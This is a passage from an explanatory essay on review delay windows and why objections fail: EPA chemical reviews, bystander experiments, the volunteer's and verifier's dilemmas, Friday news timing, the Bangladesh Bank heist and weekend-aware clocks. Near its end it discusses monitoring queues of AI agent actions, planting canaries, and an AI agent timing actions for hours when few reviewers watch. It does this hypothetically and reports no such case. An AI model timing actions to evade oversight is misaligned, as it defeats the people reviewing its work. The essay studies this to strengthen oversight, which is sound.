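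### From silence as permission to silence as a block

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried both defaults for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. Before 2016, the company could start production when the 90 days ended unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Since an amendment that year, production can't start until the EPA has formally decided how risky the chemical is and imposed any necessary restrictions.

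Before the change, the EPA reached formal decisions on about 20% of notices, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Staff may have read the rest, but the old system left no way to tell a chemical they had judged safe from one they hadn't reached.

GAO's figures for the main type of notice show what followed:

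| Year | Decisions | Chemicals restricted or blocked until the company supplied more data | Decided within 90 days | Took more than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 88% | 7% | 53% |
| 2018 | 207 | 73% | 3% | 89% |
| 2019 | 292 | 18% | 14% | 69% |
| 2020 | 237 | 45% | 8% | 70% |
| 2021 | 85 | 58% | 6% | 71% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 20 | 80% | 0% | 90% |

From June 2016 to May 2022, the EPA restricted or temporarily blocked about 56% of the chemicals it decided on, but banned none outright. It can hardly have restricted as large a share before the amendment, when it reached decisions on only a fifth of notices. The amendment also gave the EPA wider powers, so the new default doesn't explain the whole increase.

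The EPA has formally missed very few deadlines, because a company can agree to stop the 90-day clock. EPA officials told GAO that they had obtained such agreements in almost all cases. A company that refuses gains little, because it still can't start production without a decision. The EPA also has a formal power to extend the review, but it must publish its reasons each time, which the agreements don't require. It used this power only once between 2016 and GAO's 2023 report.

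### Why the queue formed

The EPA received only 192 notices in fiscal year 2024, along with 242 requests for exemptions, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). A GAO blog post (2025) gives more than 2,600 notices for a single year, but this is probably a mistake, because it is close to the total since 2016. The FDA's drug centre receives far more trial applications than the EPA receives notices, and has only a third as long to review each one.

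Staffing explains part of the difference. The office responsible had 305 full-time positions in fiscal year 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 the division for new chemicals had only two human health assessors, who are essential to the reviews. New recruits have to work with senior staff for a long time before they can review chemicals alone, so hiring slows the reviews at first.

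Companies contribute to the delay by sending incomplete information. When missing data arrives late, the EPA often has to redo its risk assessment, sometimes more than once. In Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*, Kyla Bennett of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, said that scientists sometimes receive only a chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study. But 12 of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed for its 2025 report asked for clearer information about the process or its requirements.

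By July 2024, 409 of the 446 chemicals under review had been waiting more than 90 days, according to the American Chemistry Council's *New Chemicals Analysis*. The council represents manufacturers and wants faster reviews, but GAO also found long delays, which 16 of the 19 manufacturers in its study reported. In January 2025 GAO recommended that the EPA manage the programme's performance systematically, and the EPA agreed.

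### What does waiting protect?

Industry groups argue that new chemicals are usually safer than the ones they replace, so blocking them can prolong people's exposure to more harmful ones. These groups have an interest in saying so, but the EPA official in charge of chemical safety partly agreed. She told Congress that the delays had held back new chemicals, including some meant to replace riskier ones.

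The EPA office that reviews new chemicals also reviews those already on the market, which companies can generally keep selling in the meantime. It missed the deadline for nine of its first ten risk evaluations of these older chemicals. It found that all ten posed an unreasonable risk, but by February 2023 it had proposed restrictions under the amended law for only one, asbestos. The shortage of reviewers therefore kept new chemicals off the market while dangerous older ones stayed on sale. In October 2020 the EPA permanently moved about 15% of its new-chemical reviewers to older chemicals, which made the delays for new ones worse.

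An environmental group told GAO that speed is the wrong measure, because the law is meant to ensure a thorough review before people are exposed. This is a good reply to someone who counts only missed deadlines, but it is less convincing when the delay keeps an older, more dangerous product in use.

### The pressure to say yes

A queue also creates pressure to clear it. Companies know exactly how long they have waited and can complain to Congress, while the people a hasty approval might harm don't yet know that they would be the ones affected.

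The EPA's decisions on exemptions show how much standards can change while the default stays the same. Companies can ask for a shorter review if they plan to make only a little of a chemical or release very little of it. The EPA denied 17% of the requests it decided in 2017, then only four out of 735 over the next three years. In 2021 it denied 30%, and in early 2022 more than half. The chemicals can't have changed that much, so a change in policy is a more likely explanation, though the figures don't show whether pressure from companies caused it. The EPA may also have persuaded some applicants to withdraw instead of denying their requests.

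The EPA has found one way to speed up reviews without lowering its standards. For new biofuels, it now combines six risk assessments in one standard report, and it has extended this approach to some battery materials. The approach works for similar chemicals and frees staff to examine unusual ones.

### Which mistake costs more?

Suppose that time has run out on a case and nobody knows whether it is harmful. Let *p* be the chance that it is, *H* the harm if it goes ahead, and *D* the cost of holding up a harmless one. Letting such cases through costs *p* × *H* on average, and blocking them costs (1 − *p*) × *D*. Blocking is cheaper when:

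*H* / *D* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

For late gun checks, the FBI's figures suggest that *p* is at least 4.6%, if the unfinished checks resemble the finished ones. Blocking is then worthwhile if a sale to a barred buyer does at least 21 times as much harm as making an eligible buyer wait. Most people would probably agree that it does if the wait is a week or two, since some of those sales end in murder. But the FBI never finishes about three-quarters of its late checks, so many eligible buyers would wait indefinitely unless the law also gave them a way to force an answer. An indefinite wait makes *D* much larger, and people who value gun rights highly may reasonably conclude that blocking isn't worthwhile.

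For chemicals, *D* includes the harm from whatever people keep using in the meantime, which can be as serious as the risk under review. An agency can reduce this harm by reviewing likely replacements for dangerous chemicals first.

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although reviewers learn something about each case before time runs out. Roof's examiner already knew about his recent felony drug arrest, which made Roof a much riskier buyer than someone whose check was late because they shared a name with another person. A rule could block a sale like Roof's until somebody had read the police report, but let the sale delayed by a shared name proceed.

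## Does anyone object when everyone may?

The FDA, the FBI and the merger agencies assign each case to particular people. In many other waiting periods, a large group can object but nobody is assigned to do so. Any member of a DAO can vote against a theft, for example, yet turnout is usually low. This may be due to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when many others could act instead.

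### A seizure over the intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané tested this idea on students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom, supposedly with other students. The other voices were recordings. One supposed student said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, stammering for help and choking until his microphone cut out. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long the real student took to leave the room and find help.

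| Other listeners, as far as the student knew | Students tested | Sought help before the victim's microphone cut out | Chance that at least one listener would seek help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one listener acts, 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is the chance that each listener acts and *n* is the number of listeners. Five people who each have a 31% chance of acting will all fail to act about 16% of the time (0.69⁵). The extra listeners made each student much less likely to help but left the victim's overall chance of getting help almost unchanged. They did slow the response. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, and none of those who thought there were four others had.

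The 31% is a rough figure because the largest group had only 13 students. The experiment also produced some evidence about extra time. The researchers waited six minutes, and none of the students who stayed in their rooms for the first three came out later. These students weren't indifferent, since many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they had never decided whether to help.

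Students in the larger groups said afterwards that they had known about the other listeners but that this hadn't affected them. So an organisation probably can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they are relying on one another.

Later research confirms that people are less likely to help when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of many such studies and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer had earlier found the same pattern in an experiment where participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to the British Psychological Society, when the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those sitting with someone else did. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

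If two people decided independently and each had a 6% chance of helping, the woman would have only a 12% chance of getting help, far lower than if only one person had been there. If each had a 40% chance, she would have a 64% chance. Adding a second person can make help less or more likely, and the effect seems to depend on how obvious the danger is.

### Fights in the street

Laboratory studies usually have only a few bystanders, some of them actors told to do nothing. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, instead uses security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of the conflicts, at least one bystander stepped in to calm the situation or help a victim. The odds that someone would step in rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

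On average, nearly four of about 16 bystanders intervened, and at least one did so in 91% of cases. If each of 16 people had an independent 23% chance of intervening, at least one would do so more than 98% of the time. The actual figure was lower, perhaps because bystanders at the same scene often have the same reason to hold back, such as a weapon or an argument that looks harmless.

The 91% figure is a poor guide to how often someone will object when 16 people can use a delay window. Fights are loud and visible, and Philpot and colleagues counted only bystanders who had noticed the fight. They also counted small gestures, such as a calming touch, as interventions, and didn't separate strangers from friends of the people fighting. If 16 employees can cancel a payment but only one has opened the email about it, only that employee is comparable to a bystander in the study.

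### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the problem as a game. Any one of *N* people can solve a shared problem at a personal cost of *c*. If at least one person acts, everyone gets a benefit of *b*, which is greater than *c*; otherwise, nobody gets anything.

Someone who acts always gets *b* − *c*. Someone who waits gets the full *b*, unless everyone else waits too. Let *q* be the chance that any one person waits. The other *N* − 1 people all wait with probability *q*^(*N*−1), so waiting is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average.

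If everyone were sure to act, each person could save the cost by waiting. If everyone were sure to wait, each would do better by acting. When all of them behave in the same way, the situation is therefore stable only if acting and waiting are worth the same:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

This simplifies to *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so each person waits with probability *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). The chance that all *N* people wait is *q* multiplied by itself *N* times:

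P(nobody acts) = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

Suppose that acting costs a tenth of what each person stands to gain.

| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 10%, which is the ratio of cost to benefit. This result is more pessimistic than Darley and Latané's, because here each extra person reduces the others' efforts by more than that person adds.

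People volunteer more than this theory predicts. In an experiment with students at the University of Mannheim, Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, set the cost of volunteering at half the benefit. In theory, 50% of people in pairs and 84% in groups of five should have waited for someone else to act, but only 39% and 72% did. At those rates, nobody would act in 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, a much smaller gap than between the 25% and 42% predicted by the theory.

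The formula assumes that everyone knows about the problem, has the same amount to gain and lose, cares only about their own result and decides without seeing what the others do. It also assumes that one person's objection is enough to stop the action. Delay windows often break these assumptions. Some people never hear about the pending action, which makes failure more likely than the formula predicts. In a DAO, one small holder's vote may not be enough to stop a proposal. But people can often see whether anyone has objected yet, so they can wait and step in near the end if nobody has, provided they remember to check again.

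The game also has better solutions, in which one particular person always acts and the others never do. The group then always gets its benefit without duplicating effort. But the members have to know whose turn it is, which is why engineers have on-call rotas.

### When one person has more at stake

Under the random strategy, the person with the most to gain from acting is the least likely to act. Each person's chance of waiting must be just high enough to make the others indifferent between acting and waiting, so it depends on the others' costs and benefits. Diekmann gives the example of three people who see someone drowning, only one of whom can swim. In theory, the two non-swimmers should be more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

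Diekmann's students behaved more sensibly than the theory predicted. In some pairs, one player could secure 100 points for each of them at a cost of 10, while the other would have to pay 50 points. Players with the low cost waited only 5% of the time, compared with a predicted 50%, and players with the high cost waited 81% of the time, compared with a predicted 10%. Diekmann varied the cost of acting, but in the theory a larger stake has the same effect as a lower cost, because only the ratio of cost to benefit matters.

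At those rates, both players would wait in only about 4% of pairs, compared with 15% when the costs were equal. The difference in cost was obvious enough for both players to see who should act. A smaller difference in a larger group worked less well. In groups of five where one player would pay 40 and the others 50, players with the lower cost waited 70% of the time. Someone who cares slightly more than their colleagues about a pending action may therefore still leave it to them to object. Paying someone to watch, as Compound did with its multisig, makes the difference more obvious.

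### 650 people who can object

British ministers make much of the country's detailed law through statutory instruments, regulations issued under powers that Parliament has given them. Many follow the negative procedure, under which an instrument becomes or remains law unless either House votes to annul it within a set period, normally 40 days. Governments present several hundred of these instruments in a typical year. The House of Commons last annulled one in 1979, when it rejected an order on the price of paraffin. The House of Lords last did so in 2000, over rules for London's first mayoral election.

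MPs do propose annulments, even though responsibility is diffused across the 650 members of the Commons, any of whom can propose one. The motions usually fail because the government controls most of the time for debate and normally has enough votes to win, so an MP who notices and understands a bad regulation may still be unable to stop it. The Lords can force a vote more easily, but its unelected members are reluctant to overrule the government.

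Despite the lack of annulments, parliamentary committees with their own staff do examine the instruments, one mainly for legal defects and another, in the Lords, for problems of policy. Ministers sometimes correct or replace an instrument after a committee criticises it, and a count of annulments misses these cases. Parliament resembles the merger agencies more than a DAO because, although everyone may object, some people have the job of reading the instruments.

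### Why check if nobody cheats?

Some blockchain systems depend on volunteers far more directly. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain, which is cheaper, and then posts the results there. The main blockchain doesn't repeat the calculations. It accepts each result after a challenge period, often about a week, unless someone proves it wrong. Participants called validators are supposed to check the results. One honest validator is enough to stop a false result, but if nobody checks, a thief could take everything in the system.

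The trouble is that checking costs money and hardly ever finds anything. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse it as a game. A validator pays *C* to check a result. If the result is false, a validator who checks wins *R*, the deposit of whoever posted it, and one who doesn't check loses *L*, their own deposit. If *π* is the chance that a result is false, checking is worth *πR* − *C* on average and not checking is worth −*πL*. Checking therefore pays only when:

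*π* > *C* / (*R* + *L*)

In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a check costs $1, the reward is $1 million and the validator's deposit is $100,000. Checking is then worth its cost only if more than about one result in 1.1 million is false. If validators always checked, nobody would cheat, and then each validator could save a dollar by stopping. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes the same problem for blockchains generally, where people have too little reason to keep verifying when the system is secure and few cheat.

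A bigger reward doesn't solve the problem, because it makes cheating riskier and therefore rarer, which leaves validators less to find. In the model, raising the reward *R* makes them check less often.

Adding validators doesn't help either. In the example, a single validator checks 99.9% of the time, but each of 12 validators checks only 44% of the time, so the chance that all of them miss a false result stays at about 0.1%. That chance rose with group size in Diekmann's game, but here a thief decides how often to cheat, and fewer checks attract more cheating until checking is profitable again. False results are nearly six times as common with 12 validators as with one, though they occur only about five times in a million. Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a rollup should have as few validators as possible, plus some spares because computers go offline.

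Their alternative is to reward validators for proving that they checked, even when the result was correct. In an attention challenge, whoever is posting a result first publishes a puzzle and keeps the result hidden. Each validator works out the result and puts it, the puzzle and their own secret key into a formula whose output looks random. The validator must post a short message if the output is below a set number, and must otherwise stay silent. A validator who hasn't worked out the result can't tell which to do. Validators are paid for correctly posting a message and lose their deposit if they make the wrong choice.

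Let *P* be the chance of having to post, *p* the payment and *c* the cost of posting. Checking then pays when −*C* + *P*(*p* − *c*) is greater than −*PL*, or:

*P* > *C* / (*p* − *c* + *L*)

With a $100,000 deposit and a $1 check, validators would have to post slightly more often than once in 100,000 results, even if the payment covered only the cost of posting. In practice, the payment would also have to cover the checks and whatever validators could have earned by investing their deposit elsewhere, because otherwise nobody would want to be a validator.

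Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes a simpler test. The rollup's software occasionally picks a random validator, who has limited time to supply the two values used to calculate the posted result. In Lee's model, testing fewer than 1% of results, with penalties under $1,000, could keep every validator attentive. However, a lazy validator might get the two values from somebody who had done the work. Mamageishvili and Felten's version has a similar weakness, since a validator could ask a friend for the result. Both designs also rely on models in which people respond to money exactly as calculated, not on observations of real validators.

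Mamageishvili and Felten mention that the system's designers could also post false results themselves, more often than *C*/(*R* + *L*). These would serve the same purpose as the canaries that Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting in a queue of AI actions, and the formula gives a rough idea of how many an organisation needs. Suppose examining a payment takes $5 of a reviewer's time, and catching a harmful one instead of missing it is worth $500 to her. She has a financial reason to examine payments only if more than 1% of them are harmful, including the canaries. Most employees also care about doing their job well, so fewer might be enough. But if real fraud affects one payment in 10,000, nearly all the harmful payments she finds will have to be canaries.

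### When only one person can cancel

If diffusion of responsibility were the main reason people don't object, giving only one person the right to object would help. American law gives customers three days to cancel some purchases. The sale goes through unless the customer cancels, and nobody else can be expected to do it. The seller must give the customer written notice of the right, and the customer's own money is at stake.

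Customers rarely cancel a contract during a cooling-off period, even when they have the right to. Law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that must offer these periods, and his *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) questions whether the protection is more than an illusion. Only five of the businesses reported losing more than 10% of their customers to cancellations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014).

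Most customers may be happy with what they bought. Sovern also told Marketplace, in *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), that businesses may offer better deals because they know customers can back out. That would be the same kind of deterrence Wollmann found in mergers, but Sovern's survey can't show whether it happens.

Some evidence suggests that the right also fails people who need it. Sovern points out that customers often don't realise they want to cancel until it is too late. In Sovern's survey, businesses that told customers about the right aloud as well as in writing were more than twice as likely to have cancellations as those that only gave written notice. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as what they sell, but we would expect this result if many customers never read the notice.

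The students who thought that they alone could hear the seizure also had nobody else to rely on, and 85% of them went for help before the microphone cut out. But they had heard someone choking and begging for help, whereas a customer with a cancellation form in a folder may have no idea that anything is wrong. Making one person responsible means they can't count on somebody else to act, but it doesn't make the problem easier to notice.

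Customers may also stick with a choice simply because they have made it. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison reports research at Deakin University in Australia that found customers with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller asked them whether they still wanted to opt in. Answering required them to decide again, when they could otherwise have kept their original choice by doing nothing.

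## Are consequential actions timed for when few people are looking?

The only person who can cancel an action still takes evenings, weekends and holidays off. A four-hour window that opens at 6 p.m. on a Friday can close before anyone is back at work. This raises two questions, whether attention varies with the calendar and whether people choose their timing because of it. The questions are separate because a harmful payment can go unnoticed on a Sunday without anyone having planned it, and a manager can save bad news for a Friday even if people are paying full attention then.

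Most of the research concerns announcements, which have a date and leave traces in share prices and news coverage. It therefore provides evidence mainly about noticing, the first of the five steps, and little about what people do afterwards.

### Company news on Fridays

When a company's profits beat or miss analysts' forecasts, its share price usually moves at once and then drifts further in the same direction for weeks. If investors are distracted on Fridays, the first move should be smaller and the drift larger than on other days. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, tested this on 143,583 announcements by US companies from 1995 to 2006, 5.7% of them made on a Friday.

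The immediate gap in returns between the companies with the best earnings surprises and those with the worst was about 15% smaller for Friday announcements than for those on other days. The extra gap that opened over the next 15 weeks was about 70% larger. Trading volume was also 8% lower for Friday announcements.

The weekend gave investors two more days to read the news before they could trade again, but it didn't help them catch up. Most of the additional drift appeared only after about 30 trading days. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors may not have realised they had missed anything until they looked at the company again for another reason. Someone who misses a notice on Friday may likewise not go back to it on Monday.

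The main weakness is that companies choose their own announcement dates, so those that announce on Fridays may be unusual. Suppose shares of closely followed companies move 8% on big news and shares of obscure companies move 4%. If only obscure companies announce on Fridays, reactions will look weaker on Fridays even if investors are equally alert all week. DellaVigna and Pollet adjusted for company size and other differences but conceded that they couldn't account for every difference.

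Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, argue that such differences explain the whole effect. They studied announcements of earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share buybacks and new share issues. Vedrashko (2016) describes the test in a summary with the same title. The researchers separated companies that had ever made an announcement on a Friday from those that never had. Investors reacted less to the first group's announcements, even those made from Monday to Thursday. Within that group, they reacted no less to announcements on Fridays than on other days.

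*Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2015) measured attention more directly, by counting news articles, downloads of company filings and Google searches for more than 120,000 earnings announcements and timing how quickly analysts updated their forecasts. Attention was generally no lower on Fridays. It fell after the stock market closed, with 7% fewer articles and 19% fewer downloads, and fell further on the busiest reporting days, with 12% fewer articles and 30% fewer downloads.

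Managers nevertheless released worse news on Fridays, after hours and on busy days. deHaan and colleagues conclude that managers either are mistaken about Fridays or have some other motive. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko narrow the pattern to Friday evenings, when companies announce their worst earnings and are less likely to hold a conference call. Insiders then trade in the direction of the news, which is hard to explain if the timing is accidental.

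The dispute about investors isn't quite settled. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, found no Friday inattention in Australia, but they describe US earnings announcements as an exception to the correction, whereas Michaely and colleagues do not. Holidays seem to affect investors differently. Autore and Jiang (2019), in *The preholiday corporate announcement effect*, found that just before holidays investors reacted less to bad news but more to good news. Inattention should weaken both reactions, so a holiday mood is a better explanation.

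deHaan and colleagues found that when a company merely scheduled its announcement for a Friday, its share price fell, apparently because investors guessed that the news would be bad. Companies with worse news also gave less notice. An odd hour or short notice can therefore be a reason for anyone reviewing a queue to look harder.

### Executive orders and the evening news

US presidents can choose the day they sign an executive order, an instruction to the government that doesn't need a vote in Congress. Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, compared the dates of all orders from 1979 to 2016 with the evening television news. They measured how busy the news was by the airtime broadcasters gave to the day's top three stories, leaving out any about executive orders.

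Presidents were more likely to sign an order the day before a busy news day, but only when the opposing party controlled Congress. Five more minutes for the next day's top stories was associated with a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of a signing, from a baseline of 10%. The day after a signing matters most to presidents facing an opposing Congress because that is when broadcasters tend to carry Congress's criticism.

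This is better evidence of deliberate timing than the Friday studies. The pattern was absent for routine orders and strongest on subjects where the president and Congress had recently disagreed. It held only for news that a president could predict, such as sport and campaign events. Presidents weren't more likely to sign orders before earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings, even though these filled the news just as much.

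The study's main weakness is that it infers intent from dates. A president's own plans could fill the news and also determine when orders are ready to sign, although that wouldn't easily explain why routine orders show no pattern. Some political staff have been open about the tactic. Djourelova and Durante quote David Gergen, an assistant to Ronald Reagan, who advised releasing unwelcome news on "Friday afternoon at 4pm". On the morning of 11 September 2001, the British government adviser Jo Moore wrote that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Nobody in her office had foreseen the attacks, so staff can use an unexpected crisis in the same way.

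### Drug warnings on Fridays

In what may be the most harmful example, nobody meant to hide anything. The FDA issues a safety alert when it learns of a new danger from a drug already on sale, and from 1999 to 2016 it issued more alerts on Fridays than on any other day. Diestre, Barber and Santaló found in *The Friday Effect* that people shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media and that 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them.

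*Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022) then compared reports of side effects before and after 441 alerts, over intervals of one, three and six months. It estimates that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce side effects by 9% to 12% and drug-related deaths by 22% to 36%. The difference shrank over the longer intervals, as one would expect if news of a Friday alert does spread, but slowly.

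These figures come from an FDA database of unverified reports submitted by doctors, patients and manufacturers. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examines whether an alert itself prompts people to report side effects. If it does, the Friday effect probably looks smaller than it is, because alerts on other weekdays are better noticed and would prompt more reports. A more serious problem, like the one Michaely and colleagues found in finance, is that drugs with Friday alerts may differ from other drugs. Companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts come out on a Friday. The estimate for deaths is especially uncertain because deaths are much rarer than other side effects, so a few cases can change the result.

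Diestre and his co-authors say they don't know whether the companies or the FDA were aware of the effect. Diestre recommends holding a Friday alert until the next week. The FDA replies that it issues alerts as soon as it has the information, and Joseph Ross of Yale, who accepts that the effect is real, thinks the day matters far less than whether an alert is issued at all. The FDA could avoid the choice by issuing the alert on Friday and repeating it on Monday.

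Reviewers' own calendars can also affect when they approve things. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and just before national holidays, even without formal quotas. Drugs approved at those times had more serious side effects, especially the most rushed ones. So the days before a holiday can be risky even when reviewers are still at work.

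### Bangladesh Bank's long weekend

In February 2016, thieves used the international payment network SWIFT to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dozens of false orders to transfer money from the account of Bangladesh's central bank. They tried to take almost $1 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *Typos thwart $1 billion Bangladesh account hack attempt* (2016), and got away with $81 million. *The Lazarus heist*, by White and Lee, attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

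The orders went out on the evening of Thursday 4 February in Bangladesh, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday. The three banks involved were then at work on different days:

| February 2016 | Bangladesh Bank, Dhaka | Federal Reserve, New York | Receiving bank, Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 | Weekend | Working day | Working day |
| Saturday 6 | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend |
| Sunday 7 | Working day | Weekend | Weekend |
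| Monday 8 | Working day | Working day | Lunar New Year holiday |
| Tuesday 9 | Working day | Working day | Working day |

The New York Fed quickly queried "doubtful" payment instructions in two messages dated 4 February, according to a Bangladeshi document described in Financial Advisor's *New York Fed had major lapse in theft, Bangladesh says*. But few people were working in Dhaka, and a printer fault also helped hide the theft until Saturday. Staff in Dhaka then emailed and faxed the New York Fed to stop all unauthorised payments. They spent the weekend trying to reach someone there by phone, but nobody was available, according to Financial Advisor's *Printer error triggered race to halt $1B cyber heist*.

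The thieves' accomplices withdrew $22.7 million in Manila on the Friday afternoon, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. The other $58 million or so stayed in the bank, where it could have been frozen at any time that weekend. Late on Monday, the holiday, Bangladesh Bank asked the Manila bank to freeze the money, ABS-CBN reported in *How millions from Bangladesh heist disappeared in Philippines*. Most of the money vanished through Manila's casinos. By 2020 the authorities had recovered only $15 million, according to *What went before* (2020), from the Philippine news organisation PCIJ.

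Bank closures gave the defenders three extra days but also kept them from using the time. In contrast, staff who were at work at a bank in Sri Lanka noticed a misspelt name on a $20 million transfer, asked about it and returned the money.

The thieves probably chose the date. A court filing quoted in The Daily Star alleges that they sent the orders at the start of the weekend so they could act before either bank discovered the theft. The Manila accounts had been unused since May 2015, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Anatomy of a bank robbery* (2016). The date itself also suggests planning, because few Thursdays come just before a Monday when Manila's banks are shut. A Thursday alone would be weak evidence, since one day in seven is a Thursday.

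### Most hours are out of hours

Security companies often report that most ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, begin outside office hours. Many of these companies sell round-the-clock monitoring, so they have an interest in the result. Their figures also need a baseline. A 40-hour working week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours outside office hours, so attackers who chose their times at random would still strike out of hours 76% of the time. Attackers who work office hours on the other side of the world would nearly always strike outside the victim's office hours, even if they didn't intend to.

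BonkDAO's case is similarly ambiguous. Rekt dates the purchase of the decisive votes to 4 and 5 July 2026, a weekend that included a US national holiday. The vote closed on Monday at 09:42 UTC, before six in the morning in New York. The timing may have been deliberate, but buying late helps an attacker in any week. If attackers opened their votes on random days, the last two full days before closing would be a Saturday and Sunday one time in seven. BarnBridge's users, by contrast, lost their money on a Wednesday.

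### Clocks that allow for weekends

A defender can fix the problem without proving intent, most simply by changing how the window counts time. The US limit on gun background checks counts only business days. US merger law adjusts only the last day of the window, which 15 U.S.C. 18a(k) moves to the next working day if it falls on a weekend or public holiday.

Here is how three clocks would treat an action that an agent schedules at five on a Friday afternoon, in an office that works from nine to five:

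| Clock | Closes | Working hours inside | Closes if Monday is a holiday | Working hours inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Sunday, 5 pm | 0 | Sunday, 5 pm | 0 |
| 48 hours, then to the end of the next working day | Monday, 5 pm | 8 | Tuesday, 5 pm | 8 |
| 16 working hours | Tuesday, 5 pm | 16 | Wednesday, 5 pm | 16 |

The merger rule works well enough for a 30-day wait, which always includes some working days, though it doesn't add days to make up for holidays that fall in the middle. For a wait of a few hours or days, counting only working hours is safer.

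Whoever sets the delay also has to decide whose working hours count. A clock that followed New York's calendar would have run throughout Friday 5 February, while Dhaka was on its weekend. One that required a full day with all three banks open would have held the thieves' transfers until the end of Tuesday. It would also have held every legitimate payment sent that Thursday evening, which is a serious drawback for a central bank, so a rule like this is better suited to unusual payments.

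The equivalent for votes is to extend voting when a result changes late. Pahari and colleagues found that Angle, Origin and Frax add two days when a vote reaches quorum late. That rule would have moved the end of BonkDAO's vote from Monday to Wednesday, and it would probably also have applied to Compound's Proposal 289.

An attacker can get around this rule by meeting the quorum early and holding back the remaining votes, as Blockful feared at Moonwell. Extending the vote whenever the winning side changes near the end would cover that case too. The added time should include working hours, since a two-day extension that begins on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening.

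An organisation can also avoid starting risky actions when few people are around. IBM generally doesn't announce its earnings on Mondays, Fridays or holidays, according to deHaan and colleagues. But some actions can't wait for office hours, such as closing a security hole on a Saturday, and those need someone on duty with the power to approve or refuse them. Bangladesh Bank had a stop order ready on Saturday and couldn't find anyone to take the call. Each organisation can check its cover by ringing the emergency number on a public holiday.

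### AI agents and the clock

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent timing an action for when fewer people would be watching. Even without such timing, an agent that works at a steady pace around the clock will take about 76% of its actions outside a 40-hour work week.

Records of harm could make an agent appear to time its actions for when few people are looking, even if it doesn't. Suppose an agent submits 100 harmful actions spread evenly over the week, 24 in office hours and 76 outside them. If reviewers stop 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, about five harmful actions take effect in office hours and 68 outside them. An investigator who counted only the actions that took effect would find 93% of them out of hours and might suspect the agent of waiting for people to leave. The investigator should count every harmful action the agent submitted, including those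 reviewers stopped, and compare their timing with that of the agent's harmless work.

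## When do reviewers stop reading what they approve?

A reviewer who is at her desk, responsible for the queue and able to stop any action in it, can still approve actions without reading them. Hospitals have studied this problem for decades, because their prescribing software records how doctors respond to safety warnings. The software warns a doctor who orders a drug that could react badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor can then change the order or override the warning, much as a reviewer can cancel a held action or approve it.

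Doctors usually override drug safety warnings when they enter orders by computer. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 studies.

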